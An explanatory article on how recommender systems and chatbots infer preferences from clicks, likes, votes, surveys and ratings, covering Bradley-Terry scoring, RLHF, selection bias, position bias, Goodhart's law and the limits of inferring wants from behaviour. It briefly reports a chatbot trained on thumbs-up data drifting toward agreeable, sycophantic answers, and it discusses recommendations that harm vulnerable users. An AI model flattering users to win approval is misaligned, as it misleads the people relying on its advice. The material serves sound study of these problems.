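# Inferring human preferences from clicks, likes, votes and surveys, and the danger of recommending harmful actions

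## What clicks, likes, votes and surveys record

A recommender system is software that chooses which items or actions to present to a particular person, such as the next video, the order of posts in a feed, a route home or a diet. Chatbots do much the same when people ask them what to do. Both rely on an estimate of what the person wants. Few people write that down, so companies infer it from enormous numbers of clicks, likes and other signals. An implicit signal is behaviour, such as a click, that the person did not intend as a judgment. An explicit signal is a judgment that the person gives on purpose, such as a like, a vote, a rating or a survey answer. Companies also use the term "engagement" to mean measured use of a service, such as clicks, viewing time, comments and return visits. Engagement includes both kinds of signal, since most platforms count likes as engagement too.

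### The signals, one at a time

Clicking takes almost no effort, and viewers do it before they see the item itself. They choose from what the software has put on the screen, where each option is reduced to a title and a small picture. A click therefore records that a viewer chose one title and picture over the others shown. YouTube's account of its recommendation system describes a tennis fan who wants footage of a Wimbledon match, clicks on one promising thumbnail after another, and each time finds somebody in a bedroom talking about the match. A system that counts clicks scores each of these failed attempts as a success.

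YouTube added viewing time in 2012 for this reason. Everyone who plays a video produces this signal just by watching, and the alternative at each moment is to stop. Viewing time separates twenty minutes of highlights from a few seconds of bedroom commentary. It doesn't record whether the viewer is glad afterwards, and the YouTube engineer who wrote the account admits to spending late nights on random videos, time that could have gone to learning a language. Pauses while scrolling also measure viewing time, over shorter periods. *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, a Knight First Amendment Institute commentary on the ranking formula that Twitter published in 2023, welcomes finding no sign of such pauses in the formula, because ranking by them amplifies trashy posts that people can't help staring at.

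A like takes one tap and is usually visible to other people, and a small fraction of users give most of the likes. It can also be unclear what a user liked. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, gives the example of a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys, where a like could be for the awards, the artist or the dress. Users who don't tap "like" usually do nothing, which could mean that they disliked the post, were indifferent to it or had put their phone away. A 2022 Facebook analysis cited in the same paper found that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) surveyed 300 American YouTube users and found that 44% didn't know about the "Not interested"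 button.

Upvotes differ from likes in that the voter is openly helping to decide what strangers see. On Reddit, a site where registered users submit posts and links, a post's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, and a higher score moves it up the page (*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, 2016). Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017), in *Consumers and Curators*, logged everything that 309 Reddit users did for a year and found that they voted on 73% of the posts they rated without first viewing the content. For some posts the headline is most of the content, so the figure may overstate how carelessly people vote. A vote cast without viewing the content records a reaction to the headline, and perhaps to the score already shown beside it, although Reddit users in an earlier survey thought that social influence hardly affected their voting.

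With star ratings, the company chooses whom to ask. YouTube asks some viewers to give a video one to five stars and counts only the time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Choosing respondents at random is much better than relying on people who volunteer their opinions, even though many of those asked ignore the question. Because answers are sparse, YouTube trains a model to predict how everybody else would have answered, and the ranking relies largely on these predictions. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual survey answers, which leaves about 96% of the variation in the answers unexplained. The ratings also distinguish poorly between videos, because people mostly give fours and fives.

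Chatbot companies collect thumbs up and thumbs down, or similar ratings, from users, usually moments after they have read an answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta used a heart that users can add to a chatbot's answer with a long press. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get one. Hearts are concentrated in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use them to end a conversation warmly. They seldom give them to a refusal, even a correct one. Han and colleagues preferred hearts to thumbs partly because hearts correlated most strongly with users coming back. A new user whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs up. This is a reasonable check, but it compares one measure of engagement with another and doesn't test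 whether the answers were good for the user.

The other 99.9% of messages got no heart. To train a model to predict hearts, Han and colleagues labelled every answer without one as a zero. But *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026), which deals with traces such as copying an answer into a document, points out that a satisfied user may not copy it. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for praise and complaints in what users typed next. They labelled 109 conversations by hand and found that complaints were common in the later turns and praise was rare. In a larger, machine-labelled sample, some of the praise went to answers that the chatbot should have refused to give.

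Opinion polls and questionnaires are among the signals that take the most effort to collect. The pollster chooses the sample, the wording and the permitted answers, and the respondent spends several minutes answering for little in return. A poll leaves out people who decline, any answer missing from the list and, often, how much the respondent cares. A questionnaire covers one person's experience in more detail. Meta's long-running survey asked Facebook and Instagram users about the previous seven days, including bullying, nudity and misinformation. This can pick up harassment that automatic classifiers miss, since what counts as harassment depends on the relationship between the two people. But an answer about a whole week isn't tied to any one post, so it provides little data for training a ranking system. Survey answers also have their own sources of error.

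### Noise and bias

All of these signals contain two kinds of error, which need different treatment. Noise varies at random and averages out as data accumulate. One viewer opens the wrong video by accident, and another gives three stars on a bad morning but would have given four in the afternoon. Over a million viewers, such errors roughly cancel. Bias leans in one direction, so collecting more data doesn't remove it. If a thumbnail advertises match footage that the video doesn't contain, it misleads nearly everyone in the same direction.

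Bias can come from who responds as well as from the item. When the users who tap hearts are mostly those who came for company, the average reflects their preferences, and collecting ten times as many hearts only gives a more precise estimate of what that group prefers.

Noise is the easier problem, but it can still be severe when the effect of interest is small. An internal Facebook document quoted by Cunningham and colleagues described measures of users' feelings about the company as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

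### Three things that people call a preference

Whether a signal is wrong depends on what it should match, and "preference" can mean at least three things. Suppose a woman keeps salted peanuts in her desk and eats them every afternoon. Her revealed preference, which an observer infers from her behaviour by assuming that people do what they want, is for salted peanuts. When asked, she says she would rather eat fruit, and that is her stated preference. She then learns that her blood pressure is high, and works out that she snacks because she is hungry by four o'clock and that fruit never keeps her full until dinner. She might now settle on unsalted peanuts. That would be her reflective preference, meaning what she would want after informed thought, and neither her behaviour nor her answer would have shown it.

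Economists questioned whether choices reveal preferences long before there were feeds to rank. In *Lecture 8* of his course on training language models from human judgments, Lambert cites Amartya Sen's 1973 argument that choice and preference differ, and Albert Hirschman's 1984 argument that people have preferences about their own preferences, so preference may not be measurable at all. Most working systems are built as if preferences can be measured.

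### From choices to scores

The usual way of turning choices into numbers is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give every option i a score θi, standing for how strongly the person prefers it. The chance that the person chooses i over j is then

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θi − θj)))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. If their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring option is chosen about 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, about 95% of the time.

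A learner runs this calculation in reverse, from choices to scores. Suppose that a viewer picks cooking videos over news clips 73 times in 100. That record would be unlikely if the two scores were equal or 3 apart, and it is most likely if cooking scores about 1 higher, so the learner chooses that gap. With thousands of options, it looks for the set of scores that makes the observed choices most probable, which statisticians call maximum likelihood. Two options that were never compared directly can still get comparable scores, for example if both were compared with a third. Only the gaps between scores matter, so one score can be fixed at zero. The learner can also update the scores after each choice, raising the winner's and lowering the loser's, by more when the result was a surprise. If the favourite had a predicted 73% chance of winning, a win moves both scores by 0.27 of a step and a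 loss moves them by 0.73. This is the Elo rating used in chess, and the Stanford textbook on machine learning from human preferences derives it from Bradley and Terry's formula in this way.

The same equation is central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a chatbot to produce answers that people rate highly. Developers apply the equation to two answers to the same question instead of two videos, and the fitted score becomes the reward that the chatbot is trained to increase.

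A developer who uses this formula mainly assumes that mistakes are noise. The formula treats picking the worse option as a random error, which becomes rarer as the gap between the options widens. It cannot represent someone who reliably picks what he will regret. If it is fitted to that person's choices, the regretted option gets a high θ.

A further assumption is that a third option never changes the odds between the first two. The standard counterexample is a commuter who is equally likely to drive or to take the red bus. If a blue bus is added, identical except for its paint, the assumption implies that the commuter will choose each option a third of the time, but the commuter would still drive half the time. According to the Stanford text, the assumption also fails systematically when people differ from one another, which is probably the more serious problem for recommendation. A θ fitted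 to the pooled choices of a mixed crowd may describe nobody in it. Developers can fit separate scores for each user, and many do, but the accuracy of those scores is limited by what the user has let the software record.

People justify giving each option a single score with a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1947. The theorem requires preferences to be complete, consistent and stable in several exact senses, and in Lambert's view essentially none of these conditions hold in RLHF. Preferences drift, sometimes during the labelling itself, and they depend on how the choice is framed.

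### Hoang's roadmap

Lê Nguyên Hoang's research programme in AI alignment, the field concerned with making the goals of software match those of people, centres on the gap between behaviour and considered judgment. *A Roadmap for End-to-End Robust Alignment* (Hoang, 2020), a revision of a 2018 text, uses YouTube's recommender as a leading example and divides the problem among five imaginary workers. Erin collects data, Dave infers the state of the world from the data, Charlie scores how desirable that state is, Bob turns the scores into rewards, and Alice acts to earn the rewards. Charlie is responsible for handling preferences, and Bradley and Terry's model is one of the tools available for this.

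But Hoang thinks current preferences are the wrong target. Someone may prefer cat videos to mathematics videos and still wish they had the opposite taste. He calls this second-order wish a volition, which is close to what "reflective preference" means above, and he wants Charlie to estimate it. Nobody can observe a volition directly, but he conjectures that the answers people give on request may be closer to their volitions than the preferences inferred from their behaviour are. If so, the difference between those answers and the inferred preferences would show the direction of the volition.

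He presents this conjecture as one possible assumption in a neglected area and gives no data for it. It seems most plausible where people already know the relevant facts but fail to act on them. A question interrupts the scrolling, and someone who has to answer in words may notice that they don't much want another cat video. The conjecture seems less plausible where people lack the facts, because asking doesn't supply them. The Reddit voters were giving explicit judgments, mostly on things they hadn't opened. YouTube concedes that a viewer may report being very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. More thought and better information would change that answer.

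### When the recommendation is an action

When the learner recommends films, missing facts about the viewer matter little. A bad film wastes an evening, and the viewer knows by the end that it was bad. Advice about a diet, a drug or a share trade can have effects that last for years after the session, and some of them can't be undone. Whether the advice is good may depend on whether the person takes another prescription drug, or on how much of the money is borrowed. Hidden context is a fact like these that changes what is good for the person but that the learner does not see. The feedback also comes too early, because people rate the answer before they act on it.

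Chatbots now give a lot of advice. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, found that practical guidance was among the three most common topics. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* summarises usage figures in which practical guidance accounts for 29% of conversations, the largest share, and requests for information or advice make up 49% of messages. Much of this must be harmless. But OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that deeply personal advice had become a common use within about a year and had not been a primary focus of its safety work. In the same post, it acknowledges that thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which it had begun to use as a reward in training, can favour agreeable answers. Rare errors also matter at large scale. Hoang points out that a system that is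 right 99.9999% of the time still errs once in a million decisions, and that recommender systems make billions of decisions a day.

A recommendation causes user-specific harm when it hurts some people but is harmless or good for most. For example, most adults can safely follow a fasting plan that limits eating to between noon and eight in the evening every day, and some lose a little weight and are pleased. The same plan is dangerous for someone with an eating disorder because it turns skipping meals into a rule and gives them a respectable reason to follow it. Similarly, Cunningham and colleagues note that diet videos may be fine for many people, but a feed full of them could disproportionately affect a viewer with an eating disorder.

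She may well click on the fasting plan faster than most people, since fasting is already on her mind, and read it to the end. If a chatbot proposes the plan, she gives it a thumbs up because it agrees with what she was hoping to do. Asked for a rating a week later, she gives five stars and means it. An office worker who has lost two kilos and feels fine also gives five stars. The two ratings are identical in the data, which doesn't include her diagnosis because she has never typed it in.

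## Statistical theory: why more data do not remove bias

More data reduce noise but not bias. For several common flaws in the data, statisticians can calculate the size of the bias, and it is larger than most people expect. For example, a difference of about two percentage points in voting rates between people with opposing opinions can make 50,000 votes only as informative as 21 answers from people picked at random.

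### Who answers

Suppose a company has a million users and half of them are satisfied. It adds a voting button, and 5% of users press it. Satisfied users are slightly more likely to vote: 6.1% of them do, compared with 3.9% of dissatisfied users. The company therefore receives 30,500 votes from satisfied users and 19,500 from dissatisfied ones, and concludes that 61% of its users are satisfied.

The textbook margin of error for 50,000 answers is about 0.4 percentage points, so the company would put satisfaction between 60.6% and 61.4%, when it is actually 50%. The textbook margin accounts for random sampling error but not bias, and *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, gives this omission as the reason more data can mislead people more.

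Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the whole error:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The error is the average among people who responded minus the average among everybody. Here f is the share of people who respond, σ is the standard deviation of the answers, which measures how much people differ, and ρ is the correlation across the whole population between responding and the answer a person gives or would have given. In the example, σ is 0.5 because half the answers are 1 and half are 0, the middle term is √19, or about 4.36, and ρ is about 0.05. Multiplying the three gives 0.11, the company's error of 11 percentage points.

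Meng's formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds however people decide whether to respond. But it assumes their answers are accurate and therefore omits the error introduced when a user votes "satisfied" out of politeness.

Most researchers would dismiss a correlation of 0.05 as negligible. Random sampling keeps it much smaller, though. When a pollster draws people at random from a population of N, ρ is typically around 1/√N, which is 0.001 for a million users. The voters' correlation is fifty times that, and so the error is about fifty times what a random sample of 50,000 would typically produce. Meng turns this into an effective sample size, meaning the number of random answers that would be equally accurate:

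effective size ≈ (f/(1 − f)) × (1/ρ²)

For the voting button, this is about 21. The company could have got an equally accurate estimate by asking 21 randomly chosen users, provided all of them replied.

Expanding the service to 100 million users who vote at the same rates doesn't reduce the bias. The service would collect five million votes, but they would still show 61%, and that estimate would still be only as accurate as one from 21 random answers. The textbook margin of error would shrink to 0.04 points, making us more confident in the same wrong estimate. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

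A campaign to increase voting may not help either. If everybody became ten times as likely to vote, half of all users would press the button, but 61% of the votes would still come from satisfied people. The middle term of the formula would fall to 1, but ρ would rise to 0.22 and cancel the gain. The company would do better to narrow the gap between the two groups' voting rates. Halving it, to 5.55% against 4.45%, would make the same 50,000 votes as informative as about 83 answers from randomly chosen users, which is four times as many as before but still very few.

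For a given correlation, the error grows as the response rate falls. If 0.1% of people respond, roughly the rate at which Meta's users gave hearts to chatbot answers, the middle term is about 32. A correlation of 0.01 would then shift measured satisfaction by 16 points. Large election surveys have gone wrong with even weaker correlations. Meng estimates a ρ of about −0.005 for Donald Trump's supporters in 2016, which would make 2.3 million answers about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

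A company can't calculate ρ from its votes, because everyone in the data has voted. It needs other data, which it could get, for example, by persuading a random sample of non-voters to answer, or by using an estimate of ρ from a similar case where the true result later became known, as it does after an election.

Analysts more often adjust the weights. If heavy users vote more and are also happier, an analyst can give each light user's vote more weight, which removes the part of the bias that comes from usage. But satisfied light users may still vote more than dissatisfied ones, and the weights don't correct for this. According to Meng, unequal weights also magnify any remaining bias, and weighting is unlikely to reduce the correlation in a large, self-selected dataset to the tiny level that random sampling guarantees.

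Big, flawed datasets can still be useful. Meng compares a survey that invites a random 1% of a population and gets replies from 60% of them with administrative records that cover 80% of the population. The records give the better estimate unless their ρ is more than about 26 times the survey's. Very high coverage limits the error, whoever is missing. Clicks have this advantage over votes because nearly every active user leaves some, though users can't click on items they never noticed.

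### What the software showed

The usual way to describe this problem is the examination model, which splits a click into two events:

P(click) = P(the user sees the item) × P(the user wants it)

Suppose item A is at the top of a page, where 90% of users see it, and 30% of users would want it. Item B is further down, where only 30% of users see it, but 60% of users would want it. Out of every 1,000 visitors, 270 click on A and 180 click on B. A company that ranks by clicks keeps A at the top, where it keeps getting more clicks than B. After a million visitors, the counts are about 270,000 and 180,000, and the larger sample makes the wrong order look more certain.

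Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, correct for this with inverse propensity weighting, which statisticians had long used for uneven samples. An item's propensity is the probability that the user sees it, and each click counts for one divided by that probability. A click on A counts for 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and a click on B counts for 1/0.3, or about 3.3. A's 270 clicks become 300 and B's 180 become 600, so B ranks first. These are the clicks the two items would have received if all 1,000 visitors had seen both. The method works in general because the expected number of clicks is proportional to the propensity, so dividing by the propensity cancels its effect. The method also does not require interpreting the absence of a click, which is as ambiguous as the absence of a like.

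The propensities come from a small experiment in which the search engine sometimes swaps its top result with one from lower down. If the same article gets a third as many clicks in fifth place as in first, users are presumably a third as likely to look at fifth place. These ratios are enough, since doubling every weight leaves the ranking unchanged.

Joachims and his co-authors tested the correction on simulated clicks. The software that learned from raw clicks hardly improved with more clicks, and even five times as much data had no effect. With weighted clicks, it kept improving and approached the quality of a ranking learned from complete human ratings. The experiment demonstrates well that bias can persist as data grow, but it is a weak test of the correction, which was almost certain to work because the simulation generated clicks from the same examination model that the correction assumes.

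Their live test is better evidence that the method helps in practice. On a search engine for scientific articles, they mixed results from the weighted and unweighted rankings on one page and counted which ranking's results got more clicks. The weighted ranking won on 95 queries, lost on 60 and tied on 102. The test was small, and it again used clicks to judge the rankings.

The correction fails when nobody sees an item, because there are no clicks to weight. It is also unreliable when almost nobody sees the item. Suppose that 0.1% of users see a video and that 60% would want it. In 1,000 visits the video will probably get no clicks, and its estimated appeal will be zero. If it gets one click, that click counts as 1,000 and the estimate is 100%. The estimates average 60% over many repetitions, but any single one is close to worthless. Joachims and colleagues reduce the problem by capping the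 weights, which reintroduces a little bias but makes the estimates much less noisy.

Wrong propensities also distort the estimates. If the company believes that 60% of users see item B when only 30% do, it adjusts B's 180 clicks to 300 and concludes that B is tied with A. Joachims and his co-authors found that overestimating small propensities was tolerable and usually better than making no correction, but that underestimating them could make the results much worse by giving enormous weights to a few rare clicks.

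Weighting cannot correct for people's trust in the ranking. People tend to assume that the top result is good because the software put it there, and some click on it even when they don't want it. Suppose that half of the people who see A without wanting it click anyway. A now gets 585 clicks per 1,000 visitors, 270 from people who want it and 315 from people who don't. Dividing by 0.9 gives 650, which again puts A ahead of B's 600.

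*When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2020) proves that no choice of weights can correct this in general. Weights make up for clicks that are missing because users didn't look, but trust adds clicks that shouldn't be there. The paper's correction therefore subtracts before dividing. For A, the company would subtract 450, the number of clicks an item nobody wanted would get in that position. It would then divide the remaining 135 by 0.45, the extra chance of a click when a visitor does want the item. This gives 300, the correct figure.

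The company now has to know how trusting its users are. If it guesses that 60% rather than 50% of uninterested viewers click on the top result, the estimate for A falls from 300 to 125. If it guesses 40%, the estimate rises to about 417. *Mixture-Based Correction for Position and Trust Bias in Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (2021) points out more generally that this correction remains biased whenever these inputs are wrong.

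Many companies, including Airbnb and Yandex, use a two-tower model to estimate the effect of position and the appeal of the item together. One neural network scores the item from its features, another scores its position, and the model adds the two scores to predict clicks. When the company ranks items, it uses only the item's score. Researchers have noticed that these models perform worse when the clicks they learn from were collected with a better ranking.

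*Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) examines two explanations. The simpler one is that the data may not be enough to determine the answer. If A always appears first and B always second, A's clicks could mean that A is good, or that first place is valuable and A is mediocre. Adding 1 to the score for first place and subtracting 1 from A's score changes none of the predictions, so a billion more clicks on the same arrangement would not show which explanation of A's clicks is right. To separate them, items must sometimes change places, or very similar items must appear in different places. These comparisons must connect all the positions in a chain, but they need not compare every pair directly. A ranking system with high confidence in its order seldom changes it, so it provides few of these comparisons.

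Even with enough swaps, a two-tower model can go wrong if it misdescribes how users behave. A good ranking then makes the error worse if the model's mistakes correlate with the positions that ranking gave the items. If the model describes users correctly, the ranking that collected the clicks introduces no bias. Hager and colleagues propose a reweighting that reduced the error in simulations. Their main contribution is to warn that a company can apply a standard correction to any amount of data and still be unable to separate an item's appeal from the effect of its position.

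Even a perfect correction estimates only how many people would click on an item if everyone saw it. The woman with an eating disorder would very probably click on the fasting plan, so if the plan had been low on her page, clicks would have understated its appeal to her, and the correction would move it up.

### When users write the questions

With chatbots, the same people usually decide what the software responds to and then judge the response. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, analyse this with the tools of causal inference, the branch of statistics that works out what would have happened under different circumstances. They treat a question and two candidate answers as if they were a treatment in a medical trial, and the rater's choice as the outcome. A company that trains a chatbot on ratings wants to know which answer people would prefer in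 conversations that nobody has rated. Past ratings can tell it, but Kobalczyk and van der Schaar rely on some conditions:

- The recorded choice is the one that the person really makes when shown that question and those answers. They call this consistency.
- Nothing unrecorded influences both the conversations that people have and the answers that they prefer (unconfoundedness).
- Every relevant combination of question and answers has some chance of appearing in the data. This is positivity, and it resembles the requirement that users have some chance of seeing every item on a page.

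These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Unconfoundedness is the easiest to violate when users write their own questions. For instance, doctors ask about obscure medical topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like them, while other users rarely ask such questions. A chatbot trained on these ratings may infer that people in general like jargon in medical answers, even though the ratings come mostly from doctors. More ratings of the same kind would strengthen that inference. Similarly, approval of a fasting plan from people who asked for one is weak evidence that it would suit someone who asked why she is always tired.

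Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest assigning questions to raters at random, as clinical trials assign treatments, so that raters' interests don't determine what they rate. Raters would still differ from one another, so pooling their choices would remain a problem.

They also tested what happens when two qualities usually occur together. Using a public collection of chatbot answers scored for truthfulness and for following instructions, they simulated a rater who gave instruction-following three times as much weight as truthfulness. They then trained models on this rater's choices without giving them the scores. When the two qualities had a correlation of 0.6 in training, the model correctly predicted 67.8% of new choices on similar data, but only 59.7% on data where the correlation was negative. The training correlation explains only part of this drop, since accuracy also fell, from 69.3%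 to 64.5%, when the qualities were uncorrelated in training. The remaining loss is only about 3 percentage points, but the training condition was realistic, since the correlation in the original collection is 0.63.

In their second experiment, the models failed more completely. The data came from a well-known set of ratings in which some people had judged how helpful answers were, mostly to ordinary requests, and others had judged how harmless answers were, mostly to provocative ones. Each model received the rater's goal as an input. When each goal appeared with only one type of request in training, every model did well on new cases with the same pairing. But when the models had to predict what a rater concerned with helpfulness would prefer on a provocative request, they were right less than 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Accuracy improved when the training data included some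 mismatched cases. It improved further with a model designed to ignore the type of request, but that design made little difference when there were no mismatched cases.

The choices in the mismatched cases were synthetic, and a real company wouldn't know each rater's goal, which should make its problem harder. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore trust better data collection more than they trust more sophisticated models. A company could ask people why they preferred an answer, or vary one quality of the answers while holding the others fixed.

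### What maximising does to errors

A recommender system estimates how good each item is and then chooses the items with the highest estimates. This selection creates bias even when the errors in the estimates are purely random.

Suppose that the true values of a large collection of videos follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The company's measurement of each video adds independent noise, also normal with a variance of 1. The noise is as often positive as negative, so on average the measurements are correct. Now take a video that the company has measured at 3. It might really be worth 3 and have had no luck, or it might be worth 1.5 and have had 1.5 of luck. The second combination is about nine times as likely, because it needs two moderately unusual things instead of one very unusual thing. On average, such a video is worth

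3 × (variance of true values)/(variance of true values + variance of noise) = 3 × 1/2 = 1.5

The exaggeration grows with the number of candidates. The highest-scoring of 1,000 videos will typically measure about 4.6 and be worth 2.3, while the highest-scoring of a million will measure about 6.9 and be worth 3.4. The company is still right to search the larger collection, because the video it finds will typically be worth more, but it should expect the measurement to overstate that video's value by a larger amount.

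More data do help here. If the company averages 100 independent measurements of each video, the variance of the noise falls to 0.01, and a video with an average measurement of 3 has an expected true value of about 2.97. But this improvement depends on the errors being independent, and a misleading thumbnail causes errors that are shared across measurements, so averaging does not remove them.

People often describe this danger with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, try to establish when this is true. (Hoang is also the author of the alignment roadmap.) They write the measure as

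M = G + ξ

where G is the goal, meaning the true value, and ξ is the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. They then ask what happens to G as a system selects an ever smaller fraction of items with the highest M. They assume for most of their results that the discrepancy is independent of the goal, so that bad items are no more likely than good ones to have inflated scores.

The answer depends on the tail of the discrepancy's distribution, or how quickly extreme values become rare. In a normal distribution, very large values are so rare that they hardly matter. They are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution such as a power law, where doubling the size of a discrepancy reduces its probability by the same factor however large it already is.

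| True value (G) | Discrepancy (ξ) | As selection becomes stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | True value keeps rising, although the measure slowly becomes less useful for comparing the top items |
| Evenly spread between 0 and 1 | Exponential | True value rises and then levels off |
| Evenly spread between 0 and 1 | Power law | True value rises and then falls back to the average of the whole collection |
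| Power law | Power law, thinner tail than G | The measure remains an excellent guide |
| Power law | Power law, thicker tail than G | Among the top items, higher scores go with lower true values |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call it a weak Goodhart's law when further maximising is useless, and a strong one when it does harm.

In a simplified example, a million videos have true values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 100 of them have a misleading thumbnail that adds 10 to their score. A company that recommends the top 1% by score gets all 100 of these and the best 9,900 of the others, with an average true value of 0.99. If it recommends only the top 100, it gets only the videos with misleading thumbnails, and the average true value falls to 0.5, the same as choosing at random. Yet across the whole collection, the score has a correlation of about 0.94 with true value, which most analysts would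 consider excellent.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough rule for how small a top fraction a system can safely select when discrepancies follow a power law and true values are bounded. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, the system shouldn't select much less than the top half. With a correlation of 0.99, it can select as little as about the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. A service that picks 20 videos from a million selects the top 0.002%. The rule is too pessimistic for the thumbnail example, where all the errors are in 100 videos, and for cases where true values also have a heavy tail. In one such case they computed, the harm began only when the system selected about one item in four million.

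The assumption that a measure's errors are independent of true value is doubtful for recommender systems. Someone filming in a bedroom has more to gain from a misleading thumbnail than someone with excellent match footage, who can advertise it honestly. If inflated scores are most common among the worst items, strict selection produces results that are worse than average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that there is no limit to how bad this can get. In their construction, the error has mean zero and the same small variance at every level of true value, but maximising the measure drives the true value towards minus infinity because the worst items have the heaviest-tailed errors. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) follows this up without assuming independence. In one of its examples, large errors tend to accompany low true values, and maximising the measure pushes the true value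 down to its minimum. The effect of maximising a measure therefore depends on how its errors relate to true value as well as on how heavy their tail is.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the software has already recommended. They tried 100,000 settings of a simple recommendation algorithm and scored each one twice, once with the correct strength of drift and once with an estimate that was too low. The two scores had a correlation of 0.8. But the setting that scored highest with the low estimate scored 986 with the correct strength, while the best setting scored 56,539.

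They don't regard this toy model as compelling evidence about real services, and they don't measure how the discrepancies are distributed on any platform. They argue that feedback loops, in which the software changes the users who then supply its data, tend to create heavy tails, as researchers believe happens in financial markets. The argument is plausible, but their theorems mostly assume that the goal and the discrepancy are independent, which they concede is probably untrue of a deployed system.

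## Models of behaviour: when what people do is not what they want

Even if a company corrected for who votes, what its software showed and every other distortion in its data, and could predict exactly what each user would do in any situation, it couldn't work out from those predictions what any user wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* by modelling a person as two parts. A reward function records how much the person wants each action in each situation. A planner, which contains all of the person's foresight, impatience and mistakes, turns those wants into behaviour. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, and any set of wants can produce any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

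### Three readings of one man's evenings

Take a man who watches short videos in bed until one o'clock every morning. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three accounts that fit any behaviour perfectly. Applied to him, they look like this:

| Reading | What he wants | How he chooses | What to recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | To do exactly what he does | He always takes the best option | More videos |
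| Fully anti-rational | To do anything except what he does | He always takes the worst option | Anything but videos |
| Indifferent | Nothing in particular | He follows a fixed routine that ignores his wants | It makes no difference |

The first account gives a reward of 1 to whatever he does in each situation and 0 to everything else. The second gives −1 to whatever he does and pairs this with a planner that seeks the lowest reward. The third gives 0 to everything.

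More observation doesn't help us choose between these readings of his behaviour. If he deletes the app on Monday and reinstalls it on Tuesday, then on the rational reading he wanted it gone on Monday and back on Tuesday. If he complains to his wife about the late nights, then on that reading he wanted to complain, because talking is an action too. Survey answers are likewise evidence of what people want only if we assume that people mostly mean what they say, which is usually reasonable but doesn't come from the data.

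Most people would prefer a fourth account, in which he enjoys the first hour, finds each further video hard to resist, and is sorry in the morning. Scientists often choose the simplest of several theories that fit equally well, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that this rule doesn't favour the fourth account. They measure an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. The rational reading needs little more than a description of the man's behaviour and an instruction to label it as what he wants. The fourth account also has to specify how strong the temptation is at eleven o'clock and at half past twelve, for which videos, and how tiredness changes it. Real biases involve a lot of this kind of detail. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods,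 and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

We can't even use simplicity to tell the sensible account from its exact opposite. If we reverse all of the man's wants and reverse his planner, every prediction stays the same and the program grows by only a couple of minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the three absurd readings are close to the simplest possible, as long as the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They argue, but do not prove, that any sensible reading is more complicated.

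The theorem applies to people inferring one another's wants as much as to software, yet people do this all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a sensible choice, and that these "normative assumptions" aren't learned from observation. Every recommender system relies on some. Engineers who use Bradley and Terry's formula assume that mistakes are random, and those who label a post as clickbait assume that people click on it without really wanting to see it. The theorem mainly rules out inferring preferences without such assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few of them, together with enough data, will be sufficient.

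### Assuming particular mistakes

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) present a program that infers people's wants and mistakes together. It assumes that people have false beliefs, make random slips and suffer from a type of impatience called hyperbolic discounting.

Hyperbolic discounting divides the value of a reward that is d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures how impatient the person is. If k is 1, $110 tomorrow feels like $55 today, so the person prefers $100 now. But $110 in 31 days feels like $3.44 and $100 in 30 days feels like $3.23, so they plan to wait the extra day. On day 30, they change their mind and take the $100. Economists call people naive if they don't foresee such reversals and sophisticated if they do.

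Evans and his co-authors applied this to imaginary people looking for lunch on a small street map. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. Another branch of the shop is closer to where she started, so she probably didn't plan to get doughnuts. Her route makes sense if she is naive and impatient, because she wanted the cafe until the doughnuts were a few steps away. Beth has similar tastes but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route to the cafe to avoid the doughnut shop.

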